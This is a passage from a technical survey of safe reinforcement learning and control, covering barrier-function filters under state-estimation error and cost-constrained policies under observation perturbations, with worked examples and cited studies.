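A standard barrier filter needs the function h, the dynamics f and g, and the current state. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) say the main limitations are the need for a model and the difficulty of designing h. Learning can help with both, but each of the learned filters described here still takes the current state as input. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) name partial observability and large state spaces as the main obstacles to wider use.

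The state usually includes velocities, which can be harder to measure than positions. In the cart's condition a ≤ d − 1 − 2v, underestimating the speed by 0.1 metres per second has the same effect as overestimating the distance by 20 centimetres. A cruise-control filter also needs the speed of the car ahead. In the experiment with five cars, the agent received the position, speed and acceleration of all the other cars.

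Learning the dynamics does not reveal every sensor error. If a distance sensor always reads too high by the same amount, the error cancels when the software subtracts one reading from the next. The learned model of the cart's motion can then be accurate even though the cart stops too close to the wall.

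## Barrier functions when the state is only estimated

A barrier filter that works from a sensor reading keeps the reading inside the safe set, and the machine itself may be elsewhere. Take the cart whose controller sets its speed directly and which must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Given the true distance d, its filter allows speeds of up to d − 1. Given a reading d̂, it allows

v ≤ d̂ − 1

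If the sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.5 metres, the cart slows and settles where the reading is 1 metre. It is then 0.5 metres from the wall, inside the 1-metre limit. A barrier normally pushes a system back to safety after it crosses the limit, but this filter calculates that the cart is exactly at the limit, so it makes no further correction.

An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.5 metres can subtract that bound from every reading, which changes the rule to v ≤ d̂ − 1.5. The table shows where the cart stops under each rule.

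| Sensor | Stops without the margin (m) | Stops with the margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| reads 0.5 m too far | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| correct | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| reads 0.5 m too near | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With the margin, the cart never enters the forbidden metre. But the filter has no measurement of the sensor's actual error, so it applies the margin in every row and sometimes holds the cart back unnecessarily. If the sensor reads too near, the cart stops a metre short of the line, twice the error bound. The effect of this conservatism depends on the task. A cart that has to unload at a shelf 1.4 metres from the wall can't reach it even when the sensor is correct. In a passage 3 metres wide, where the cart must keep 1 metre from both side walls, a 0.5-metre margin on each side shrinks the permitted strip from 1 metre to a single line.

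### A margin for any barrier function

For most machines, an error in the state affects the barrier condition in several places at once. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) used Lipschitz constants to derive a margin that covers all these effects. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its value can change per unit of change in its input, so the function 3x has the constant 3.

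Let x̂ be the state estimate and ε the error bound, so that the true state x lies within a distance ε of x̂. The standard condition requires

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

at the true state, but the controller can evaluate the left side only at x̂. Let K_f, K_g and K_α be the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and α(h). Moving from x̂ to x can lower the first term by at most K_f ε and the third by at most K_α ε. It can lower the second by at most K_g ε‖u‖, because the input multiplies any change in L_g h. The true state therefore meets the standard condition if

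L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖)

For the cart, L_f h is 0 and L_g h is −1 everywhere, so K_f and K_g are both 0. The remaining term, α(h) = d − 1, changes by 1 per metre, so K_α is 1. The condition becomes v ≤ d̂ − 1 − ε, which is the same subtraction as before.

In other cases the margin is larger than necessary. If the cart's input is its acceleration, the standard condition for the barrier d − 1 − v is a ≤ d − 1 − 2v. The Lipschitz constants are 1 for L_f h = −v and √2 for α(h) = d − 1 − v, so the method lowers the permitted acceleration by about 2.41ε. But an error of size ε can change this limit by at most √5 × ε, or about 2.24ε. The method overestimates the change because it adds the worst-case errors for the two terms, and no single error is the worst for both. The excess is small here, but it can determine whether any input satisfies the condition.

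The term K_g‖u‖ matters when the effect of an input depends on the state. For example, steering right takes a robot away from a post on its left but towards one on its right. An input in the best direction raises h at the rate ‖L_g h(x̂)‖‖u‖, but it also increases the required margin by εK_g‖u‖. If εK_g is at least as large as ‖L_g h(x̂)‖, no input is certain to help, however strong. The condition then has a solution only if it already holds with no input.

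This sets the largest tolerable error for each state. Dean and colleagues suggest using this limit to plan data collection, so that a perception network gets more training images from states where the limit is small.

### Where the error bound comes from

A network's average error on test images does not bound its error on any single image, and one large error can cause a breach. Dean and colleagues model the error at a state as a constant plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples. They derive such a bound for one simple type of regression, but it holds with high probability only for a given measurement, not for every measurement the machine will take.

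They also assume that each measurement in principle determines the state uniquely. Aliasing violates this assumption, and so does a single camera image if the state includes velocity. The safety proof needs only the error bound, but uniqueness allows more data to shrink that bound. If two positions 1 metre apart produce the same image, any estimate from it is wrong by at least half a metre for one of them, no matter how many images the network was trained on.

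Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe set limited its tilt and how fast the tilt changed. In one test, the tilt reading was too low by a constant equal to the error bound. In another, a regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and tilt from a virtual camera. In both tests, a standard barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside from the same starting state. The largest error during the robust filter's camera run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the proof did not strictly cover that run. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the slopes between neighbouring grid points, which could miss a steeper slope between two of them.

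In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a real Segway that was not allowed to drive past a line 2 metres from the origin. A stereo camera estimated its position. They set the error bound at 0.4 metres after comparing the camera's estimates with motion-capture measurements. They also built the barrier from a backup manoeuvre, so that the filter would command only forces the motors could deliver.

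They then drove the Segway towards the line at 1 metre per second. With the standard filter, the estimate stayed behind the line, but the Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both the estimate and the Segway stayed behind the line. A simulation with a constant error of 0.4 metres, essentially the same case as the biased cart, gave the same result. The paper presents one hardware run with each filter, which confirms the mechanism on a real machine but doesn't provide a failure rate.

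### A margin that needs no error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, start from the controller's output. A controller that sees x̂ instead of x applies a somewhat different input from the one it should. If the difference has size D, it can lower ḣ by at most D × ‖L_g h‖. Their robust control barrier function therefore requires

L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖²

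The designer picks the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂, and the controller evaluates everything at the estimate. If D is at most γ₁, the first term on the right covers it completely and the machine stays in the safe set. If D is larger, the second term limits the damage. With α(h) = h, the machine stays in a larger set where

h ≥ −(D − γ₁)² ÷ (4γ₂)

Suppose the designer of the biased cart sets γ₁ to 0.3 and γ₂ to 0.1. The rule becomes v ≤ d̂ − 1.4, and the sensor error of 0.5 metres changes the speed by 0.5 metres per second, so D is 0.5. The formula allows a breach of 0.2² ÷ 0.4 = 0.1 metres, and the cart does stop 0.9 metres from the wall.

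This filter doesn't need a bound on the estimation error to run, but the designer needs one to determine which guarantee applies. If the control inputs have no limits, the filter can use any valid standard barrier, even though a measurement-robust version of that barrier may not exist. Nanayakkara and colleagues give an example in which a system starts slightly outside its safe set. When the estimation error exceeds a certain size, the measurement-robust controller lets the state grow without limit, while their filter keeps it within a bounded region.

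The constants are hard to choose. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a corridor, with a planned path that repeatedly went beyond the walls. They biased the state estimates so that the vehicle always seemed safer than it was. A standard barrier failed at an error level of 0.1. With γ₁ and γ₂ both at 2, the vehicle was safe at that level but stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed its path. Raising the constants further can reduce safety, because a small error in the state estimate then causes a large error in the control input.

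### One input for every possible state

If the estimation error has a known bound, a filter can also search for one input that satisfies the standard barrier condition at every state within that bound. This corresponds to a shield that allows only actions permitted in every possible state. The method avoids the excess margin that comes from adding separate worst cases, but it imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each possible state.

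*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to solve this problem. The constraint depends on the state only through L_g h, which is the effect of the input, and L_f h + α(h), which is the margin that remains without any input. The pairs of these values for all possible states form a region. Replacing that region with its convex hull rules out no additional inputs, because a linear constraint that holds at two points also holds everywhere between them.

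If the filled region has flat sides, finding its worst point for a given input is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value, and any valid solution of the dual gives a bound on how bad the worst point can be. The computer can therefore search for an input and a proof of its safety in a single quadratic program. If the region has a more complicated shape, the filter encloses it in a simpler one and becomes somewhat more conservative.

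One of their examples has a safe set from −1 to 1 and an estimate of exactly 1, with the true state between 0.95 and 1.05. At the estimate, the input has no effect on h, and the measurement-robust condition has no solution. Yet an input of 2 satisfies the standard condition at every possible state. At 1.05, which is outside the safe set, this input drives the system back towards the set. At 0.95 it pushes the system towards the edge, but the system has not yet reached the edge and its natural motion is away from it. Taking the worst case of each quantity separately combines the lack of room at 1.05 with the harmful push at 0.95, although no state has both.

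In a simulation of a point that the controller accelerates along a line, the measurement-robust filter had no solution when the error bound exceeded 0.1. The filter by Tan and colleagues kept the system safe at every error level they tested. Having a safe input at one moment does not guarantee that one will exist at the next, and they leave this problem open.

Like the support-based shield, this filter works poorly when different possible states require opposite actions. If a robot is heading straight for a post and its position error is larger than the post, no sideways push helps in every possible state, so the filter can only brake.

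### Worst case only for the uncontrolled motion

The 2026 design by Rober and colleagues is a compromise between evaluating the condition at the estimate and imposing it on all possible states. Their drift-measurement-robust barrier function requires

min over s of [L_f h(s) + α(h(s))] + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0

where s ranges over all states within the error bound. The filter assumes the worst about how the machine will move on its own, but evaluates the effect of the input only at the estimate. If the estimate puts the robot slightly to the right of the post's centre, the filter steers right and does not wait for certainty.

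To see what this leaves unprotected, split the left side of the standard condition at the true state into three parts:

- the left side of the drift-robust condition, which the filter keeps at zero or above
- the difference between the true value of L_f h + α(h) and its worst value, which cannot be negative
- [L_g h(x) − L_g h(x̂)]u, the difference between what the input really does and what it would do at the estimate

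Only the last part can be negative, so any breach must come from it. For the cart, this part is always zero because slowing down has the same effect at every distance. At the post, it can be large because steering right when the robot is actually left of centre brings it closer to the post.

Rober and colleagues add a certificate that the computer can check after choosing an input. Let G(u) be the input's effect on h at the estimated state minus its worst effect at any possible state. If the left side of the drift-robust condition is at least G(u), the input satisfies the standard condition at every possible state. Suppose one unit of steering raises h at a rate of 0.5 at the estimate but lowers it at a rate of 0.2 in the worst possible state. Then G(u) is 0.7, and the certificate holds if the left side is at least that large.

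When the filter has to correct a proposed input, it makes the smallest correction that works, which brings the left side to exactly zero. Unless another constraint pushes the input further, the certificate then holds only if G(u) is also zero. For an obstacle that the robot could pass on either side, the certificate will therefore often be missing when the filter intervenes. A missing certificate does not mean that a breach will follow, because the actual motion is usually better than the worst case. The paper does not report how often the certificate held in its experiments.

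A second version, the neural measurement-robust barrier function, replaces the worst-case search with a neural network that takes the estimate and the error bound and returns a margin. The network first learns to imitate the drift-robust filter, then trains on simulated runs with constant sensor biases, with penalties for breaches, unnecessary corrections and large margins. This makes the filter faster and less conservative, but it no longer has a formal guarantee.

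### Tests on simulated and real robots

Rober and colleagues first simulated a robot moving in a plane, with acceleration as the input. A controller drove it straight at a goal behind an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. In each run, the estimate had a constant bias of up to ε metres in each position coordinate and half that figure in each velocity. They ran each filter 1,000 times at each of six values of ε from 0 to 0.5, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

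The drift-robust and neural filters had no collisions at any error level, while the standard barrier collided more often as the error grew. The filter by Tan and colleagues was among those that had trouble choosing a side. With γ₁ and γ₂ both at 0.2, the fixed margin was too small for large errors, and with both at 1, it slowed the robot down even when the errors were small. An adaptive version, which adjusts γ₁ and γ₂ to the error, had no collisions up to ε = 0.2 but collided from 0.3 onwards.

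They repeated the test on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which also had to stay within altitude and tilt limits. The following table gives the results for ε = 0.3 and the computing time per decision.

| Filter | Collisions | Out of time | Time to goal (s) | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| Fixed margin, constants 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 | 0.51 |
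| Fixed margin, constants 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 | 0.54 |
| All possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 | 45.28 |
| Drift-robust | 0% | 0% | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| Neural | 0% | 0% | 4.56 | 0.57 |

In Rober and colleagues' own figures, the filter that considers all possible states had no collisions, either here or at ε = 0.1, although they write that every earlier filter failed more often as the error grew. This filter's flights took only about 0.1 seconds longer than those with the drift-robust filter, and 2–3% of them ran out of time. Its main disadvantage on the quadrotor was computing time, which was 20 times that of the drift-robust filter and 79 times that of the neural one. It takes 45 milliseconds per decision, so it can make only about 22 decisions per second.

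With no collisions in 1,000 runs, the true collision rate is probably below 0.3%. This estimate applies only to errors like the simulated ones, which were constant during each run and never exceeded the bound given to the filter.

On the four-legged robot, the standard filter avoided both obstacles in 7 of 10 runs, and the neural filter did so in all 10. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the standard filter by chance about one time in ten, so the count alone is weak evidence. The recorded paths strengthen the case because they show that the standard filter's collisions came from the bias and drift that the neural filter allowed for. The researchers had set the error bound to cover both the bias they added and the drift they had seen in earlier runs. A robot on unfamiliar ground might slip more than that, and a bound that is too small leaves part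 of the error uncorrected. If the cart's reading is 0.8 metres too far and the filter subtracts only 0.5, the cart stops 0.7 metres from the wall, 0.3 metres too close.

In these robot tests, a fixed controller proposed the inputs, but a learning agent could be harder to protect. For instance, the policy that learned to fly close under a ceiling earned its reward at the edge of the safe set, where even a small estimation error can cause the system to leave that set.

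### Using what is known about the estimator

The designs so far take the error bound as given. Output-feedback designs calculate it from how the estimator works. A typical estimator uses a model to predict how the state will change, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If engineers know the model, the size of the corrections and the largest possible measurement noise, they can calculate how the error bound changes over time.

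Suppose the cart's speed is known exactly, its starting distance is uncertain by up to 0.5 metres, and each reading is off by at most 0.1 metres. If the estimator closes the gap between estimate and reading at a rate of 1 per second, the error after t seconds is at most

0.5e^(−t) + 0.1(1 − e^(−t))

After 3 seconds, the bound has fallen to 0.12 metres, so the filter can use a much smaller margin by the time the cart approaches the wall. A constant sensor bias of 0.5 metres would count as measurement noise of up to 0.5 metres, and the bound would stay at 0.5 metres.

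In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2022) argue for designing the estimator and the controller together, because a separately designed pair may be unsafe even without disturbances. They construct barriers for two types of estimator, one whose error stays in proportion to the disturbances and one whose error stays within a stated bound. They tested both approaches in simulations and on a quadrotor. According to Tan and colleagues, the method assumes that the effect of the input on h never changes sign, which would exclude the robot in front of the post.

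*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* also handles input limits. Like the recovery-based shield, it predicts the path of a backup manoeuvre from the current state estimate. It surrounds this path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. If the whole tube lies in the safe set and ends in the backup controller's region, the manoeuvre is also safe for the true state. The filter then looks for the smallest correction that keeps a safe backup manoeuvre available. If it finds none within the input limits, the backup controller takes over, so the filter always has a safe action available.

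The tube widens along the path because a small difference between two starting states can grow. A general formula multiplies the current error bound by e^(Kτ) after τ seconds, where K comes from the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics. For the cart with acceleration as its input, K is 1, and the tube becomes 7.4 times as wide over a 2-second manoeuvre. An exact calculation, possible because the cart's equations are linear, gives a factor of only 2.4. With K = 5, the general formula would make the tube about 22,000 times as wide over the same 2 seconds, too wide to fit in any safe set, so the method needs short manoeuvres or a more precise bound.

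The proof assumes exact dynamics, bounded measurement noise, and sensors from which the estimator can reconstruct the state. It also requires a known bound on the estimation error inside the backup region, and a backup controller that tolerates errors of that size. These assumptions suit machines that engineers can model precisely, such as spacecraft, better than a robot walking on loose ground.

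### Limiting the probability of a breach

Some sensor errors, such as normally distributed noise, have no hard limit and will eventually exceed any bound. Belief-based designs replace the bound with a probability distribution. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* reviews earlier work that includes designs built on two common estimators. A Kalman filter describes the belief by its average and spread, and a particle filter describes it by a large sample of possible states.

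Suppose the cart's belief about its distance is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The probability that the cart is within 1 metre of the wall is at most 1% if

m − 2.33σ ≥ 1

The left side minus 1 can serve as a barrier whose state is the belief, the pair m and σ. With σ = 0.2 metres, the margin is 0.47 metres, about the same as for the error bound of 0.5. A good measurement reduces σ and therefore the margin. But a measurement can suddenly shift m, and the new belief may violate the condition even if the controller has made no mistake. A belief barrier therefore has to allow for future measurements, unlike a standard barrier.

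One method uses a function B of the true state that is never negative and is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set. The probability that the state is outside the safe set is then at most the average of B over the belief. If that average starts at 0.01 and the controller picks only inputs that are not expected to raise it, the probability of being outside the safe set at any given later moment is at most 1%.

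The probability of leaving the safe set at some point during a run can be higher than the probability of being outside it at any one moment, because different runs may leave at different moments. To limit this probability, the designer can treat any exit as permanent, so that B stays at 1 or more afterward. If the average of B starts at 0.01 and may rise by up to 0.0001 per step, the limit for a run of 1,000 steps is 0.01 + 0.1, or 11%. Keeping the limit low over a long run requires a very small allowance per step, as with probabilistic shields.

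Belief-based designs depend on a correct model of the sensor errors, and an unmodelled bias can do more harm in them than in a design with a fixed error bound. Suppose the cart stands still and averages 25 readings, each with independent noise of 10 centimetres. Its belief then has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the margin shrinks to less than 5 centimetres. If every reading overstates the distance to the wall by 0.5 metres, the cart can approach to within 0.55 metres of the wall while the filter's calculated risk is still 1%. Averaging more readings would shrink the margin further.

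### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about the errors and on whether a single input is safe in every state the machine might be in.

| Design | What the designer must know | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust | error bound, Lipschitz constants | small errors, and inputs whose effect changes little between nearby states |
| Fixed margin | nothing about the errors to run it, but a bound to know the guarantee | uncertain error sizes, strong motors, and tasks where a small breach is tolerable |
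| All possible states | error bound | few state variables, and a response that is safe in every possible state |
| Drift-robust or neural | error bound, and simulated runs for the neural version | obstacles that a robot can pass on either side, if a formal guarantee at every moment is not essential |
| Output-feedback with a backup | accurate dynamics, the estimator's error behaviour, a backup manoeuvre | limited inputs, and estimates that improve during operation |
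| Belief-based | probability distribution of the errors | errors without a hard limit, and tasks where a small stated risk is acceptable |

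## Limits on expected cost, and what observation errors do to them

Shields and barrier filters need information about the state before every action, whereas a cost limit is applied only during training. The trained policy then turns each observation into an action without a separate safety check. An observation error therefore can't corrupt a check, but nothing intervenes when the policy responds badly to a wrong reading.

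### The constrained problem

Let J_R(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns in an average run, and J_C(π) its average total cost. A CMDP poses the problem

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ κ

where κ, also written d, is the cost limit. In a team, the limit may apply to each agent or to the agents' combined cost.

Suppose the can-collecting robot no longer receives a penalty of 3 for running flat. A failed search now brings no cans and has a cost of 1, and a shift lasts 150 steps. If the robot recharges whenever its battery is low, it collects 250 cans per shift on average and never runs flat. If it always searches, it collects 280 cans and runs flat 10 times.

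With a limit of κ = 4, the first policy is safer than it has to be and the second breaks the limit. When the battery is low, the best policy searches with probability 0.73 and otherwise recharges, which gives 262 cans and exactly 4 rescues. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that makes the same choice every time in a given state, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to choose at random.

### The Lagrangian method

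The Lagrangian method puts a price λ on cost and lets the algorithm adjust the price. It uses the function

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − κ)

where the multiplier λ is never negative. Take any policy and look for the λ that makes L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, L falls without end as λ grows. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value of L is simply J_R(π), at λ = 0. The policy with the highest lowest value is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

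The algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current price, and then it changes the price by

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − κ))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is too costly and falls while there is cost to spare. The designer chooses κ, which has a clear meaning, and does not have to guess a penalty weight.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) updates the policy by multiplying the probability of each action by an exponential of its estimated long-run value, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the robot currently searches on a low battery 80% of the time, which leads to 5 rescues per shift, and λ, the penalty per rescue, is 4. A search on a low battery brings 1.8 cans on average and a 10% chance of a rescue, so its immediate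 value is 1.8 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. Recharging brings nothing immediately but leaves the battery high, and under the current policy a high battery is worth 1.83 more than a low one. After a search the battery is high only 10% of the time, so recharging gains 0.9 × 1.83 = 1.65 in later value, which makes it better than searching by 0.25.

With a step size of 1, the update multiplies the 4-to-1 odds of searching by e^(−0.25). The new odds are 3.1 to 1, a probability of 76%, and rescues fall from 5 to 4.4 per shift. With η = 0.2, the multiplier rises to 4 + 0.2 × (5 − 4) = 4.2.

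Larger policy updates can make the method oscillate. In this example, each extra rescue brings in 3 extra cans, so the robot does best to always search when the price is below 3 and to recharge when it is above 3. Suppose the algorithm finds the best policy at each price and starts from λ = 0 with η = 0.2. The price rises to 3.6 and then repeats a cycle of five updates, in which the robot always searches for two and always recharges for three. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 4, but each policy in it has a cost of either 10 or 0. The guarantee that Zaccaria and colleagues prove for their algorithm likewise covers the average over all the policies that training produces, not the final policy.

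### Attempts to steady the training

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced in 2017, searches at each update only among policies close to the current one, a neighbourhood known as the trust region. It looks for the policy with the most reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit. The prediction is approximate, so the policy can still exceed the limit.

PID control, from 2020, keeps the multiplier but changes how it is updated. The ordinary update adds up all past excesses over the limit, so it reacts late and then overshoots. PID control adds a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. With the settings one later robustness study used, a cost 10 above the limit raises the multiplier by 1 immediately through the proportional term, while the accumulated term grows by only 0.03 per update. The proportional term disappears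 when the cost returns to the limit.

*CSPO* (2026) scales each correction by how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy, because standard updates can overshoot where that response is strong. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a control technique that includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases, and report up to 74% fewer violations.

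Errors can also come from the critic, the neural network that estimates future cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with the average cost of 1,000 actual episodes and found them consistently too low in both CPO and the PID method. When a policy is over the limit, training favours the actions with the lowest estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only because of an error. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 9 three times out of four and 11 otherwise, so it averages 9.5. Gao and colleagues counter this by adding a cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones.

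### What the average leaves out

As with the two delivery robots, a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still cause rare disasters. A policy that causes a disaster of cost 100 in 1% of episodes meets a limit of κ = 1, and a test of 50 episodes has a 61% chance of showing no cost.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that CPO and the Lagrangian methods all constrain an expected cost, and it lists several alternatives. One limits the average of the highest cost in an episode plus a multiple of that cost's variance. If the multiple is 0.1 and each disaster happens in a single step, the policy with rare disasters scores 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9, while a policy that incurs a single cost of 1 in every episode scores 1. Another adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the limit can apply to almost every episode and not only to the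 average.

### Where accurate information enters

During training, the algorithm needs correct cost signals. These are easy to get in a simulator, but on a real robot a detector has to register each breach. If it misses half of the can-collecting robot's rescues at random, a limit of 4 recorded rescues allows 8 actual ones. A detector that misses a fraction m of breaches at random raises the effective limit from κ to κ/(1 − m).

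Systematic gaps in sensing can be worse. If a robot's only impact sensor is on its front bumper, rear collisions add nothing to the recorded cost. Training then does not discourage them, and may even encourage them if reversing quickly earns more reward. The recorded cost contains no information about these collisions, so it cannot be used to bound the harm they cause. False alarms make the policy too cautious.

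*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses the case in which nobody has written down the cost function, so an algorithm must learn both the cost and the limit. Training then enforces the learned constraint, and the result is safe only if that constraint is equivalent to the true one. Costs derived from text depend on their source in the same way.

The policy does not receive the cost as an input, so the instruments that measure it are needed only in training. A laboratory could track a robot with motion-capture cameras to record every breach, then deploy it with only its own cheap sensors. This is an advantage over a shield, which would need the accurate tracking for as long as the robot operates.

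The limit, however, applies to J_C, an average over the situations and observations that occurred in training. If a fault later makes the robot's battery meter always read "high", the trained policy will keep searching on a low battery. The multiplier is used only during training, so even 30 rescues in a shift would not change the policy.

### Learning to be safe without seeing the hazard

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, argues that a cost limit can still be useful when the agent cannot see what it must avoid, because cost shapes the policy during training just as reward does. For example, if the obstacle is usually on the left, the robot at the fork can learn from collisions in training to turn right without ever seeing the obstacle. But if the obstacle is later on the left only half the time, the same policy collides in half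 of its runs.

Hao's experiment shows how such a policy fails, although it uses rewards and penalties rather than a cost limit. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal past two pillars that it could not observe. The pillars drifted around fixed positions, so the arm could learn roughly where they were but not their thickness. When penalised only for collisions, it learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars. When Hao then increased the pillar radius from 30 to 55 millimetres, the arm reached the goal without a collision in fewer than 10% of runs.

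Raising the collision penalty 25 to 50 times produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. A penalty that started 80 millimetres from the pillar's surface worked much better. With it, the arm kept a distance of 47.9 millimetres and stayed above 88% at every radius, though its path was about 19% longer. A cost that counts only collisions has the same weakness as the first penalty, because it is zero until contact. Hao suggests a cost that depends on distance but did not test one.

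If the hidden facts change during a run, the agent needs memory. Zaccaria and colleagues study this as a constrained POMDP, in which the agent sees only observations but the cost depends on the true state. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of image-based tasks, presents the same kind of problem. Because a complete history of observations would keep growing, Zaccaria and colleagues let the policy use only the last l actions and l + 1 observations, and treat each such window as the state of an ordinary CMDP.

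This works if old observations gradually stop mattering. They assume that whenever two histories lead to different beliefs, each new action and observation shrinks the difference by at least a fraction ρ. The tiger problem does not meet this condition. The tiger stays behind its door while the agent listens, so the first sound is as informative as the latest. Where the condition holds and each step costs at most 1, the error in a policy's total cost is at most

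δ = 2(1 − ρ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

A policy that meets the training limit κ − δ in the simplified model therefore also meets the original limit κ in the real problem.

A useful bound can require a lot of memory. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, a window of l = 3 gives δ = 25, which is useless because the total cost can never exceed 10. With l = 8, δ is 0.78. The test task, a 7-by-7 grid, has 5 possible observations and 4 actions, so there are 40,000 full windows for l = 3 and 128 billion for l = 8. In the experiments, which used exact values instead of learned ones, longer windows reduced both the lost reward and the average violation. Like any POMDP method, this one does not protect an agent whose sensors behave differently after training.

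### Why the best policy has no slack

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of what happens when a cost-constrained policy receives wrong observations. In its model, only the observation changes, by at most ε in each entry, while the true state, the reward and the cost function stay the same.

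The analysis is limited to problems in which some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best safe one, since otherwise an agent could ignore the cost limit and simply maximise reward. In these problems, the best safe policy has an expected cost J_C exactly equal to the limit κ.

The proof is by contradiction, which the can-collecting robot can illustrate. Suppose the best policy averaged 259 cans and only 3 rescues per shift, with a limit of 4 rescues. Before each shift, the robot could choose at random to search for the whole shift with probability 1/7, and otherwise follow this policy. The average would rise to (6/7) × 3 + (1/7) × 10 = 4 rescues, which is still allowed, and to 262 cans, so the original policy was not the best. The same kind of mixture is possible whenever a policy leaves some of the budget unused.

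When a policy has no budget left, any observation error that raises its average cost breaks the limit. This result applies to the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. But a policy can be well under the limit and still be at risk. Liu and colleagues trained one with an average cost of 0.16 against a limit of 5, and it was still extremely vulnerable to observation errors.

They also derive an upper bound on the damage. Let L be the policy's sensitivity to its observations, measured as a Lipschitz constant. Let C be the highest cost of a single step, and p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. An error at one step can then add at most

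2Lε × (pC + γC ÷ (1 − γ))

to the expected cost. The factor 2Lε limits how far the error can change the choice of action, and the bracket is the most that a bad choice can cost now and later. If errors occur at every step, the bound is

J_C ≤ κ + 2LεC × (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) × (p + γ/(1 − γ))

where p is now the highest such probability in any state. The excess over κ is zero if there is no error, or if the policy ignores its observations. It grows with both the sensitivity and the error size, and faster than in proportion.

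As a safety guarantee, the bound is very weak. With the experiments' γ of 0.995 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost can never exceed 200. The bound falls below 200 only if Lε is less than about 0.0012, which means observation errors can shift only about 0.1% of the probability from some actions to others. A calculation for a single policy might be more useful. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) looks for the largest change in the observation model that keeps a given policy's value above a threshold. If the reward were minus the cost, this would test a cost limit.

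### Worst-case errors and random noise

In the Car-Run task of Liu and colleagues, a simulated car earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries. It incurs a cost for every step in which it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. Each episode lasts 200 steps. Liu and colleagues trained policies with the PID Lagrangian method and a cost limit of 5, then changed each entry of the observation by up to 0.05.

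| Observation error | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.16 |
| Random | 553 | 16.7 |
| Chosen to change the action most | 501 | 0.04 |
| Chosen to maximise cost | 625 | 184.0 |
| Chosen to maximise reward | 625 | 184.1 |

Observation errors chosen to maximise cost raised it from 0.16 to 184. The reward also rose by 11%, which suggests that the car was speeding through most of the episode. The average cost counts breaches of the speed limit but does not measure how close the car comes to it, so a policy can drive just below the limit at no cost. Small errors then put the car above the limit at every step, which probably explains why a policy so far below its cost limit was still fragile.

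Errors chosen to maximise reward did the same damage. Any policy that earns more than the best safe one must break the cost limit, so an error that pushes the reward high enough also makes the policy unsafe. An operator who monitors only the task reward would see an improvement. Errors chosen to change the action most, which are standard in tests of ordinary reinforcement learning, made the car slower but no less safe.

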